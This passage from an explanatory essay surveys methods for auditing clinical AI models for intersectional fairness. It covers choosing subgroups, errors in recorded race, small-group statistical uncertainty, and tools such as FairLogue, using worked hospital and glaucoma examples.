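One alternative is to start from documented oppression. Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). They wanted a definition of fairness to protect every combination of the chosen attributes and to correct differences that stem from structural oppression, but they left room for legal, political and contextual judgment in applying these criteria. That judgment has to be local, because Mahamadou and colleagues point out that American frameworks omit caste, which may matter in South Asia, and the urban-rural divide, which may matter in parts of Africa.

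A history of oppression is a good reason to check a group, but it does not predict what the check will find. Gasdaglis and Madva describe an experiment in which people recommended a starting salary for an applicant to manage a shop. They recommended less for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man. An auditor who checked only gay Black men, because they belong to two disadvantaged groups, would have missed both pay gaps.

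The hospital could instead start by listing the patients for whom an error would be most dangerous. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast-screening system that American regulators had cleared. The system performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some groups defined by imaging and pathology, which a demographic audit would have missed. But a list based only on clinical danger might not include race or sex, and then the hospital could not tell whether the harm fell mainly on Black women. It could combine the two approaches, for example by comparing Black women who have diabetes with white men who have diabetes.

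### Asking patients, clinicians and developers

At Stanford Health Care, Mahamadou and colleagues asked people who would use, build or be affected by three AI tools whether some patients were more likely than others to come to harm. They spoke to 28 people, 11 of them patients, and identified 11 groups.

| Tool | Purpose | Groups at risk |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Predict when a repeat blood test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it | Patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis; those with low platelet counts; those with certain diseases; groups defined by length of stay |
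| HeartRead | Use heart tracings to find people who may have a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days | People with limited English; poor or homeless people; patients from outside Stanford; people with conditions such as diabetes, mental illness or frailty |

A clinician explained that patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed need several more days of tests, even when their results have been stable. A developer said that a heart tracing that looks like disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. A table of results by race and sex could hide false alarms among these athletes, because most Black patients are not young athletes.

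The concern about language shows why the hospital's response to a prediction matters. Patients who cannot read English may misunderstand their discharge instructions or medicine labels and return to hospital. SendOff could predict those returns accurately and pass an audit of its error rates while the hospital kept giving patients instructions they could not read.

These interviews added many characteristics to consider but few combinations of them. Only one group, young Black athletes, was clearly intersectional, and a developer named it. One clinician could not think of any way LabAlert might be unfair to racial minorities. The study did not test the tools on the 11 groups, although a developer said that earlier versions of SendOff had worked poorly for people with the conditions in the table. All the patients came through Stanford's partnership programme, which probably attracts few people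 who are homeless or speak little English.

Interviews also leave the final decision with the hospital. Mirsch and colleagues propose a veto that would let communities block a use of their data.

### Letting an algorithm search

An algorithm can look for badly served groups that nobody has named. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this with a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They sorted the test images into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and on image features from a second, non-medical model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, race, age and the angle of the X-ray.

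The method explains part of that difference. In the least accurate cluster, the model flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts but also 98% of those that were not enlarged. The defining feature of this cluster was a high predicted score. If an algorithm groups images that a model tends to flag, the group will have few missed cases and many false alarms, whatever else the patients have in common.

The clusters were also only weakly associated with social position. They were most strongly associated with the angle of the X-ray and with equipment such as tubes and drains. Sex was mildly associated with five clusters, and Pacific Islander was the only ethnic category significantly associated with any. Two clusters of patients with medical devices had similar profiles but true positive rates of 39% and 15%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

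A hospital would want to know about such faults, but it could not tell from the clusters alone whether the model disadvantaged Black women. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) presents a way to find patients on whom clinical models disagree. It recommends using the results to decide where to investigate, since they do not establish that a model is biased. The hospital could restrict a search to combinations of protected attributes, as Kearns and colleagues do, but then somebody has to choose the attributes.

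### A gap that ignores who is behind

Once the hospital has its groups, the usual measure treats them as interchangeable. If a model finds 90% of cases among white men and 50% among Black women, the gap is 40 points, and it would still be 40 points if the two groups were swapped. Wang and colleagues find this surprising in work on intersectionality, where the history of each group matters.

They suggest choosing comparisons for a reason, instead of automatically comparing the highest group with the lowest, and also reporting the order of the groups. In their data, they ranked the groups twice, once by how often each had the desirable outcome, such as a high income, and once by the model's true positive rate. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of groups in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, all divided by the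 total number of pairs.

The hospital would need a different first ranking, because kidney failure is undesirable and a high rate of it may reflect disadvantage. It could rank groups by past access to specialists. Suppose white men had the most access, followed by white women, Black men and Black women. The table compares two invented models.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap | Kendall's tau |
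|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, model 1 | 74% | 73% | 72% | 71% | 3 points | 1.00 |
| True positive rate, model 2 | 71% | 73% | 72% | 74% | 3 points | −0.67 |

Both models have a small gap, but the first exactly reproduces the existing order of the groups. One such result would mean little, because four groups fall into any particular order by chance one time in 24. Wang and colleagues are more concerned that small disadvantages add up if every algorithm a person encounters works slightly worse for the same group.

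Their experiments suggest that this can happen. An uncorrected model of income had a gap of 13.9 points between four groups defined by race and sex. Four of the five fairness methods they tried reduced it to between 2.8 and 6.7 points, but all five still gave the group with the fewest high earners a lower average rank than the group with the most. In a test with more groups, the method of Kearns and colleagues had the smallest gap, but a simpler method that gives some people's data more weight did best on rank correlation. Both measures are needed, since a model could reverse the old order and still have a very large gap.

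### What health records leave out

A hospital can only compare groups that its records identify, and those records are often wrong about race. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's medical records with the race reported by 4,333 parents in Michigan. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. When the researchers merged the answers into five or six broad categories, the match rose to between 79% and 88%.

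The errors affected some groups more than others. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But of the children whose parents identified them as Black, the records listed only 71% to 91% as Black, depending on the system. In the system with the lowest figure, most of the rest were listed as "other" or had no race recorded. In another system, parents identified 51 children as Middle Eastern, and the records listed 33 of them as white.

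Part of the problem is that staff may feel uncomfortable asking about race and enter their own guess, as Freed and colleagues note. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* also describes clerks who judged race by sight, and cites a comparison in which race or ethnicity was recorded correctly for 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients. Were, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* that race and ethnicity data in American administrative databases are more likely to be wrong for patients who are not white.

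Such errors can make a gap look smaller. The hospital's retrained model found 50 of the 100 Black women whose kidneys failed and 90 of the 100 white women. Suppose the records list 30 of those Black women as white, and the model found 15 of the 30. The audit would still show a true positive rate of 50% for Black women, but the rate for white women would fall to 81% (105 of 130). The measured gap would shrink from 40 points to 31, although no patient's care had improved. Leaving out patients whose race is missing can also bias the results, as *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* warns.

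More detailed categories don't necessarily help. One of the Michigan systems offered 49 options for race, and Freed and colleagues concluded that more options create more room for error. Catch-all categories also cause problems. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from the 2000 US census that 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic, so an auditor who dropped that category would have excluded mostly Hispanic people.

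Sometimes the data lack the category an audit needs. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary person whom airport body scanners repeatedly marked as a risk because staff had to select "male" or "female" before each scan. Nobody could calculate the false alarm rate for non-binary passengers from data with only those two values. A hospital that records gender only as male or female cannot audit its model's performance for non-binary patients, however many other attributes it records.

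Disability and migration status are also hard to study. None of the 73 papers that Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed used disability, and they think a shortage of data may explain why. They also found that routine records do not reliably capture limited English or unstable housing. Seven of the papers used region or nationality, but none used migration status itself. Asking about migration status can also frighten people. Gasdaglis and Madva recount Crenshaw's observation that undocumented women avoided reporting domestic violence because they feared deportation. For the same reason, some patients might avoid a hospital that asked about their status.

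Some of the missing information may be in nurses' and social workers' notes. Ronquillo, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The Untapped Potential of Nursing and Allied Health Data*, argue that these notes often describe a patient's home and social needs, which don't fit in the structured fields of a record. They reviewed 94 papers on AI in the health professions and found none that explicitly discussed intersectionality. The information would have to be extracted carefully, because a note records what a professional noticed and thought worth writing down.

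Even a correct entry for race does not measure racism. Were and colleagues warn that differences between racial groups often reflect social, economic and environmental conditions that a model leaves out. They cite a model for predicting deaths in hospital that became more accurate for Black patients when its developers added data such as income, language and education. Using race in place of those conditions can harm patients directly. Doctors long estimated kidney function with a formula whose adjustment for race overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their referral to specialists. If the hospital trained its model on those estimates, the model could learn the same error.

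The hospital still needs to record race for its audit, because otherwise nobody could see that the model was missing Black women. Self-identification is the accepted standard and the better guide to a patient's background. But a doctor who discriminates is responding to how the patient looks or sounds, and a clerk's guess at the patient's race may be closer to that impression. If the hospital kept both entries, it could check whether the model missed more of the women who called themselves Black or more of the women whom its staff saw as Black.

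## Whether small groups can be measured reliably

Even with perfect records, each attribute the hospital adds to its audit divides patients into smaller groups. Using n yes-or-no attributes produces 2^n groups, so each additional one doubles the number of groups, and attributes with more values increase it faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12, or 2,592 groups, excluding age.

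These are only the groups that specify every attribute. An auditor may also want to check groups that leave some out, such as Black women of any age, which brings the total to up to 3^n. In one US census dataset with 12 protected attributes and 138,554 people, Němeček and colleagues count about 56 million possible groups.

Medical datasets also yield very small groups when patients are divided by several characteristics at once. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 5,000 American diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by race, sex and age, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. A true positive rate is based on even fewer people,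 because it counts only patients who have the outcome.

### How uncertain a rate becomes

The hospital's retrained kidney model found 280 of the 400 patients whose kidneys failed, or 70%. A different 400 patients would have given a slightly different figure. If the true rate is p and n patients have the outcome, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

and about 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The table divides the 400 patients into more and more groups of equal size, and assumes that the model's true rate is 70% in all of them.

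| Groups | Patients with the outcome in each | Margin of error for each group | Average gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±4.5 points | – |
| 2 | 200 | ±6.4 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 100 | ±9.0 points | 9 points |
| 8 | 50 | ±12.7 points | 18 points |
| 16 | 25 | ±18.0 points | 32 points |

In a group of 25, the model could appear to find anything from 52% to 88% of cases. The hospital can still be sure of very large differences. It had 100 patients with kidney failure in each of its four groups, so the 40-point gap between Black women and Black men has a margin of error of about 11 points. But if each group had only 25 such patients, a real gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

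### Why the largest gap is too large

The last column of the table shows a second problem. The model is equally good for every group, yet an audit of 16 groups would on average report a gap of 32 points. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, which tend to be the ones most distorted by chance. Splitting patients into more groups makes each estimate noisier and also adds more estimates that could be extreme by chance.

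Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that measures other than the gap also have this fault. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150, and all six summary measures they tried overstated the true differences. A developer who compared a model across 15 age groups and 40 languages might therefore conclude that it was less fair across languages than across age groups, only because there were more languages. The developer might then make the model worse for everyone by retraining it to fix a problem that did not exist.

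Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. With 25 patients per group, the squared standard error is 0.0084. If the 16 observed rates had a variance of 0.0100, subtracting this error would leave 0.0016. The estimated standard deviation between groups would fall from 10 percentage points to 4.

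Putting a margin of error on this figure is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the existing data and repeats the calculation on each. Resampling adds its own sampling error, so correcting only for the error in the original data is not enough. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, none of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals included the true variance of zero. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both errors, more than 99% did. In census data on income, a model's true positive rate had seemed to differ by race and by age, but after the second correction the researchers could no longer rule out that it was the same for everyone. FairLogue, a toolkit for auditing clinical models, accounts for chance by comparing the observed gaps with those that appear when group labels are shuffled at random.

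The corrected variance prevents false alarms, but it does little to reveal a single neglected group. If a model's true positive rate were 50 points lower for one group than for 99 others, the standard deviation across groups would be only 5 points and would not identify the neglected group.

### Three conditions for a fairness measure

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small numbers undermine the usual definitions of fairness as well as the estimates. In a group with one patient, a model's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so a rule requiring nearly equal accuracy across groups makes no sense there. Some researchers have responded by relaxing the rule for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues propose three conditions any such measure should meet.

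The first, which they call minimal justice, is that a measure should not hold a model to a lower standard for some groups, particularly groups that have suffered discrimination. This is modest, since it requires equal weight for disadvantaged groups, not extra weight.

Consistent conceptualization requires a measure to apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions, and for most measures that idea is that groups should be equal. A definition by Molina and Loiseau fails this condition because it allows severe discrimination as long as few enough people are likely to experience it. Differential fairness meets the condition because it limits the ratio between every pair of groups.

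The last condition, incentive compatibility, is that a measure should not discourage developers from collecting data or reward predictions they know to be wrong. Demographic parity fails on the second point, since even a flawless model can violate it.

The size-weighted rule of Kearns and colleagues violates minimal justice because it multiplies each group's shortfall by the group's share of the data. If the limit is 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass.

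The rule also discourages data collection, as an example from Himmelreich and colleagues shows. Suppose a model's performance is 0.15 in one group and 0.85 overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.007. If the developer collects more data from the group until it makes up 20%, the score rises to 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a limit of 0.05, the model would count as fair under the rule before the extra data was collected and unfair afterwards, although the model had not changed.

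The example holds overall performance at 0.85, but adding so many badly served people would lower it to about 0.72. The score would then be 0.11, and the verdict would be the same. The researchers found a similar pattern when they retrained models on increasing amounts of real data. When they added data from a single small group, that group's score rose. This happened for every small group in two datasets and, at least initially, for nearly all of them in two others. When they enlarged a whole dataset evenly, scores stayed flat or fell. The perverse incentive therefore applies mainly to developers who seek out data on a neglected group. A hospital could remove that incentive by weighting each group by its share of actual patients instead of its share of the test data, but the standard would still be lower for small groups.

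### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model is good enough for every group, whatever the differences between groups. They offer two tests, which differ in where they place the burden of proof. The optimist presumes that the model performs at least at some level c for every group until the data show otherwise. The pessimist presumes that it does not. For a group with performance m and n people, the model passes if

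- optimist: m + 1.64 × √(m × (1 − m) / n) ≥ c
- pessimist: m − 1.64 × √(m × (1 − m) / n) > c.

The model has to pass for every group, so its overall score on either test is the lowest value of the left-hand side across all groups.

Suppose the hospital requires a true positive rate of 70%, and the model finds 60% of cases among Black women over 65.

| Black women over 65 with kidney failure | Cases found | Pessimist's value | Optimist's value |
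|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 44% | 76% |
| 100 | 60 | 52% | 68% |
| 400 | 240 | 56% | 64% |

With 25 patients, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it, but with 100 or more, both fail it. A supplier facing the optimist's test would therefore do better to stop at 25, and Himmelreich and colleagues admit that this test may discourage data collection. They maintain that it satisfies minimal justice, because c is the same for every group and only the absolute number of people matters. But the model misses 40% of the women in the smallest sample and still passes, which is much the same result that the researchers criticize in the size-weighted rule.

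The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect data, but it can reject a good model for lack of evidence. Its formula can also overstate the guaranteed rate. If a group has only two patients and the model finds both, the formula gives a standard error of zero and so a guaranteed rate of 100%, whereas an exact calculation would put the lower limit at 22%.

To check the incentives, the researchers started with 20 standard datasets and dropped two on which their models made no errors. In the other 18, they found the groups with the lowest scores and retrained the models with 10% to 100% of those groups' data, in steps of 10%. Both scores mostly rose as data were added, so the optimist's test did not discourage data collection in practice. The evidence is weak because some of the lowest-scoring groups had only one or two members, and the researchers measured accuracy partly on people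 whose data had trained the models.

The same experiment shows which groups each test protects. In the census income data, 4,256 white men in their fifties set the optimist's score, and ten men in their sixties whose race was recorded as "other" set the pessimist's. In a heart disease dataset, 103 women over 54 set both scores. The model was 91.6% accurate for these women. The pessimist's test would support a claim of 87.1%, and the optimist's would allow any claim up to 96.1%.

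Neither test adjusts for the number of groups. If a model performed exactly at the required level in all 2,592 European groups, the optimist's test would still fail about 130 of them by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues mention the standard remedy, which is to require stronger evidence for each group, but don't work out how to apply it to groups that overlap.

### Bounds for many groups at once

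In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) had already developed a method that handles overlapping groups. It uses the bootstrap to set a margin for every group in one calculation.

1. Draw a new sample at random from the audit data, with replacement.
2. For every group, compare the disparity in the new sample with the original disparity, adjusted for the group's size.
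3. Record the largest difference, and repeat many times.
4. Find the value that 95% of these largest differences stay below, and use it to set every group's margin.

The margin allows for the worst group in each sample, so in large samples the bounds have a 95% chance of all being correct at once. The hospital can therefore search the results for surprising groups without invalidating the bounds.

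Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group, which means showing that the model works acceptably for it, from flagging a group that the model probably treats badly. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate but limit only the expected share of flags that are false. When they set that share at 10% and applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for having a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. An audit by race alone would not have shown how much youth mattered.

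The method protects groups that are large enough to be certified or flagged. In the version that the researchers use for most of their examples, the margin grows at the usual rate as groups shrink, until a group falls below 1% of the data. Below that size, halving the group quadruples its margin. In one simulation with 100 observations, the method certified only 4% of the groups it should have certified. With 1,600 observations, it certified 57%. Most small groups are neither certified nor flagged. The auditor at least knows that their status is unresolved, whereas the size-weighted rule would pass them.

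### Borrowing information from other groups

An auditor can also improve the estimate for a small group by using data on larger groups that resemble it, much as MAIHDA does for illness. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that describes each group by its race, sex, age and average clinical history, plus a separate term for the group itself. A penalty keeps the separate term near zero unless the data justify a larger one. The estimate for older Hispanic women then relies partly on data from other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients.

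To test this, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. A simple model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The regression's estimates were much closer to the true figures than estimates calculated separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods were about as accurate: the James–Stein estimator, which moves every group's estimate toward the average by the same proportion, and empirical Bayes, which moves the estimates for small groups further.

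The regression also narrowed the margins of error by up to 20%, but a reduction of that size would only bring a margin of 18 points down to about 14. For false negative rates, the margins were still too wide for the researchers to detect any differences between groups. Herlihy and colleagues stress that this reflects a shortage of data and does not show that the model missed cases equally often in every group. A hospital that reported "no significant difference" from such an audit could easily mislead its patients.

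Bayesian methods borrow information in a similar way and report a range of plausible values for the fairness measure. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) developed one for differential fairness, a measure that is very sensitive to small groups. In their census data, the smallest group had 9,216 people when they sorted by gender, 963 when they added nationality and 5 when they added race. Their model predicts each group's rate from its attributes, then lets the rate depart from that prediction if there are enough data. It predicted outcomes in new data slightly better than raw counts did, and the advantage was larger when the researchers trained it on only a tenth of the census data.

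Borrowing helps small groups whose experience resembles that of the larger groups they overlap with. But because it treats an unusual result in a small group as probable noise, it can hide a problem that affects only one combination of attributes, the kind Crenshaw described.

A COVID-19 model at a large health system in the American Midwest shows how much borrowing can achieve. The system used it to help decide which patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson had earlier audited the model by comparing white patients, Black patients and everyone else. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), they point out that the third category combined Asian and American Indian patients, whose experiences differ widely, so opposite errors could cancel out. They wanted to estimate, for five separate groups, how often the model would have missed high-risk patients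 if nobody had been transferred.

Their method multiplies the miss rate for all patients by the ratio of the group's share of missed cases to its share of all cases. Most of the calculation can then use the records of all 3,649 patients, and the method can also learn from records of patients who never received a risk score. The margin for Black patients became much narrower, even though the model had missed only 11 Black patients in the data. The method gave the outside records a weight of only 0.4%, so the improvement came from using the hospital system's own data more fully.

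The smallest of the five groups, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, made up 1.5% of the sample, or about 55 people. The old method estimated that the model missed all the high-risk patients in this group, and could not calculate a margin. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its margin ran from 0% to 100%. Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that this result has minimal use.

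The method also assumes that race does not help predict patients' risk once their other recorded illnesses, medicines and test results are taken into account. This is a large assumption for an audit of racial fairness, because racism could affect recovery in ways the records omit. The researchers report that their results held up in simulations that violated the assumption.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

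The remedies above produce an estimate for every group. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, instead compare two sets of people and look only for the group whose share differs most between them.

The hospital could compare the 280 patients whose kidney failure its model predicted with the 120 it missed. Black women made up 18% of the predicted cases (50 of 280) and 42% of the missed cases (50 of 120), a discrepancy of 24 percentage points. All four groups have a discrepancy of this size.

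The main attraction is that the data needed do not grow exponentially with the number of attributes. With k yes-or-no attributes and at least N people in each set, the true maximum is very unlikely to exceed the measured one by more than

4 × √((2k + ln(2/δ)) / 2N),

where the chance of being wrong is at most 2δ. With 10,000 people in each set and a 5% chance of error, this margin is 9 points for three attributes and 15 points for twelve. The hospital missed only 120 patients, and its margin for three attributes would be 83 points.

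The measure needs less data mainly because small groups can hardly affect it. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases overall but misses every case in a group that accounts for 1% of them. That group would make up 3.3% of the missed patients, so its discrepancy would be 3.3 points, well within the 9-point margin. Němeček and colleagues later proved that, for selection rates, the measure always selects the same worst group as the size-weighted rule. The measure therefore shares the weakness that Himmelreich and colleagues identified, and mainly protects groups that are large, or moderately large and very badly treated.

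The experiments also excluded groups with fewer than ten people. Němeček and colleagues concede that some groups have too little data to evaluate reliably, and that neglecting them shows the limits of a technical approach to intersectional bias. Their software, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), also lets an auditor name one group and check it against a chosen tolerance, but this does not provide any more data on that group.

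### Dropping groups, merging them or finding more patients

The most common way to deal with small groups is to leave them out of the audit. This makes the remaining figures more reliable but does not protect the people left out. Lum and colleagues warn that it can marginalize these groups further, since a developer has no reason to fix an error that doesn't appear in the audit.

Merging small groups keeps their members in the total but can make them as hard to see as excluding them would. Even researchers who develop methods for small groups do this. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans into "other" in their census data. Wastvedt and colleagues combined 14 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients, and also removed everyone who had marked "other" or more than one race.

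The hospital could instead collect more data on the groups it is least sure about, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they assembled their own set of faces. To estimate a true positive rate of 70% to within 5 points, it needs about 320 patients with kidney failure from the group. If one in five patients in the group has kidney failure, it needs about 1,600 patients from the group in total. If the group makes up 1% of the hospital's patients, an ordinary random sample would have to include about 160,000 people. Several hospitals could reach 1,600 by combining their records for that group alone. The combined figure would be an average across the hospitals, and the model might still do worse for these patients at one hospital than at the others.

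## Whether intersectional audits find what single-axis audits miss

Arithmetic ensures that the intersectional gap is always at least as large as the single-axis gap, whether or not the model treats anyone unfairly. The larger gaps that intersectional audits nearly always report therefore don't by themselves show that single-axis audits hide unfairness, although researchers often take them as evidence that they do.

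### Why the gap can only grow

A single-axis rate is a weighted average of the rates of the intersectional groups inside it, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore can't be smaller in an intersectional audit than in a single-axis one. In practice it is almost always larger, because chance alone makes small groups differ.

This is true of any measure that is a share of some set of patients, such as a selection rate or a false positive rate, but not of the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for women includes comparisons between Black women and white women, which neither group's own AUROC includes. A model could therefore rank patients perfectly within each group and still rank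 women as a whole badly. The rule can also fail if the two audits use different patients, for example because the intersectional audit drops small groups.

A larger gap is therefore a finding only if the auditor shows that it is larger than chance would produce. Which group has the worst result also matters, because arithmetic doesn't determine that.

Averaging can also make a single-axis audit miss a real problem in a small group, as it would at the invented firm. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) simulated a model that performed worse and worse for one small group. The average of the single-axis gaps understated the growing problem, while the average gap between intersectional groups showed it clearly.

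### What FairLogue calculates

Souligne and Subbian (2026) introduced FairLogue, a free toolkit with three components for auditing clinical models, partly because they found practical implementations lacking.

The first is an ordinary audit. The user supplies a table of patient data that includes at least two protected attributes, chooses a type of model and sets a minimum group size. The software trains the model, makes a confusion table for each group in the test data, and reports the gaps along each single axis and at each intersection.

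The second component is for models that guide treatment, and it uses the method of Wastvedt and colleagues. Treatment distorts an audit because it prevents some of the outcomes that the model correctly predicted. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened to each patient without treatment. For a group a, they define

- counterfactual false negative rate = probability of no flag, among patients in a who would have the outcome if untreated
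- counterfactual false positive rate = probability of a flag, among patients in a who would not have the outcome if untreated.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, so the method uses only untreated patients. It gives each a weight of 1/(1 − π), where π is the estimated chance that such a patient gets treatment. An untreated patient with a π of 0.9 counts as ten patients, representing themselves and nine similar patients who were treated.

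The kidney hospital shows why the weights matter. Its model had the same true positive rate, 80%, for white men and Black women, but the hospital gave early treatment to 90% of flagged white men and only 40% of flagged Black women. Suppose early treatment always works.

| | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys would fail without treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and treated, kidneys saved | 32 | 72 |
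| Flagged but untreated, kidneys failed | 48 | 8 |
| Not flagged, kidneys failed | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate among recorded failures | 20/68 = 29% | 20/28 = 71% |
| Weight for each flagged, untreated patient | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Weighted miss rate | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |

An auditor using the raw records would conclude that the model failed white men, when the hospital had in fact treated most of those the model flagged. The weights recover the true miss rate of 20% in both groups. They work only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. They are also unstable when π is high, since eight white men here represent 80.

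The formulas printed in the FairLogue paper omit this weight. Without it, an audit of the hospital would give the misleading figures of 29% and 71%. Souligne and Subbian describe the software as a faithful translation of the original code, so it may well include the weight.

The third component drops the treatment variable and works with many more types of model. It replaces each patient's recorded outcome with a probability from a second model and calculates error rates from those probabilities.

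### From a gap to a u-value

Components two and three both end with a u-value, which Wastvedt and colleagues designed to compare a model with an imaginary fair one.

1. Calculate an error rate for each intersectional group and the absolute difference between every pair of groups.
2. Summarize the differences by their average, their maximum and their variance.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the patients, moving each combination such as "Black woman" as a unit, and leave everything else unchanged. Repeat the calculation for many shuffles.
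4. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the real summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance.

The hospital's earlier model found 50% of cases among Black women and white men and 90% among the other two groups, with 100 cases in each group, so the largest difference between groups is 40 points. Shuffling produces a largest difference of about 9 points on average, so with a tolerance of 10 points the u-value is practically 1.

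Both FairLogue studies used a tolerance of 0.1, so a u-value near zero means that the real gap rarely exceeded a shuffled one by more than 10 percentage points. A model whose gap was consistently 8 points wider than chance could still have a u-value of zero.

The same tolerance is far too large for the variance. In the hospital example, four of the six differences are 40 points and two are zero, so their variance is 0.043. That can't exceed any shuffled value by more than the tolerance of 0.1, so this u-value would be exactly zero even though the model misses half of the Black women. Auditors who use one tolerance for all three summaries should ignore the variance.

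Wastvedt and colleagues designed their test to start from the assumption that a model's unfairness exceeds the tolerance, and only a u-value close to zero rejects that assumption. They thought an ordinary significance test would encourage people to call a model fair whenever the data were too limited to show otherwise.

They tried the method on the Midwestern health system's COVID-19 model, auditing 3,519 patients in six groups defined by race (white, Black or other) and age (under 55, or 55 and over). The average and maximum differences had large u-values. The variance passed, as it nearly always would with a tolerance of 0.1. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age group, so an audit by age alone would have found most of it.

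### The glaucoma model

Souligne and Subbian tested FairLogue on a model that predicts which patients will have surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. The data came from All of Us, an American research program that prioritizes recruiting people often left out of medical research. Of 3,880 patients, 726 (18.7%) had surgery. The model was a logistic regression with 56 predictors and an AUROC of 0.709. They audited it on a held-out test set.

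| | Patients in test set | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |
| Gap by race | | 8 points | 10 points |
| Gap by gender | | 17 points | 1 point |
| Intersectional gap | | 33 points | 15 points |

Souligne and Subbian conclude that single-axis audits can mask "compounding intersectional inequities", but the order of the groups doesn't fit that description. If disadvantages compounded in this model, Black women would have the lowest true positive rate. Instead, white men have the lowest and white women the highest. The rate is 33 points higher for women than for men among white patients, but 6 points lower among Black patients. A single-axis audit would have understated this interaction between race and gender, but it isn't the pattern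 Crenshaw described.

The outcome may explain part of the result, because the records show who had surgery rather than who needed it. If white men tended to have operations for milder disease, the model would miss more of them. Patients who needed an operation but couldn't get one would count as correct predictions whenever the model failed to flag them.

The 33-point gap is unlikely to be pure chance, though chance probably enlarged it. The published table doesn't give the number of surgery patients in each group. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, the rates for white women and white men are based on about 45 and 46 people. The margin of error for the difference is then about 19 points, so the real gap could be from 14 to 52 points. This range doesn't account for the auditor having picked out the two most extreme groups. On the same assumption, if a model worked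 equally well for all four groups, the gap between the two most extreme would still average about 17 points, and would be 33 points or more about 3% of the time.

The test set figures look inconsistent. Before training, the researchers upsampled the data by adding copies of patients from under-represented categories. They describe the test set as a fifth of the data, which would be 776 of 3,880, but the table lists 785 patients by race and 835 by gender. The reported 7-point gap in selection rates between men and women also looks odd. If both had surgery equally often in the test set, the published error rates would produce that gap only if about 46% of them had surgery.

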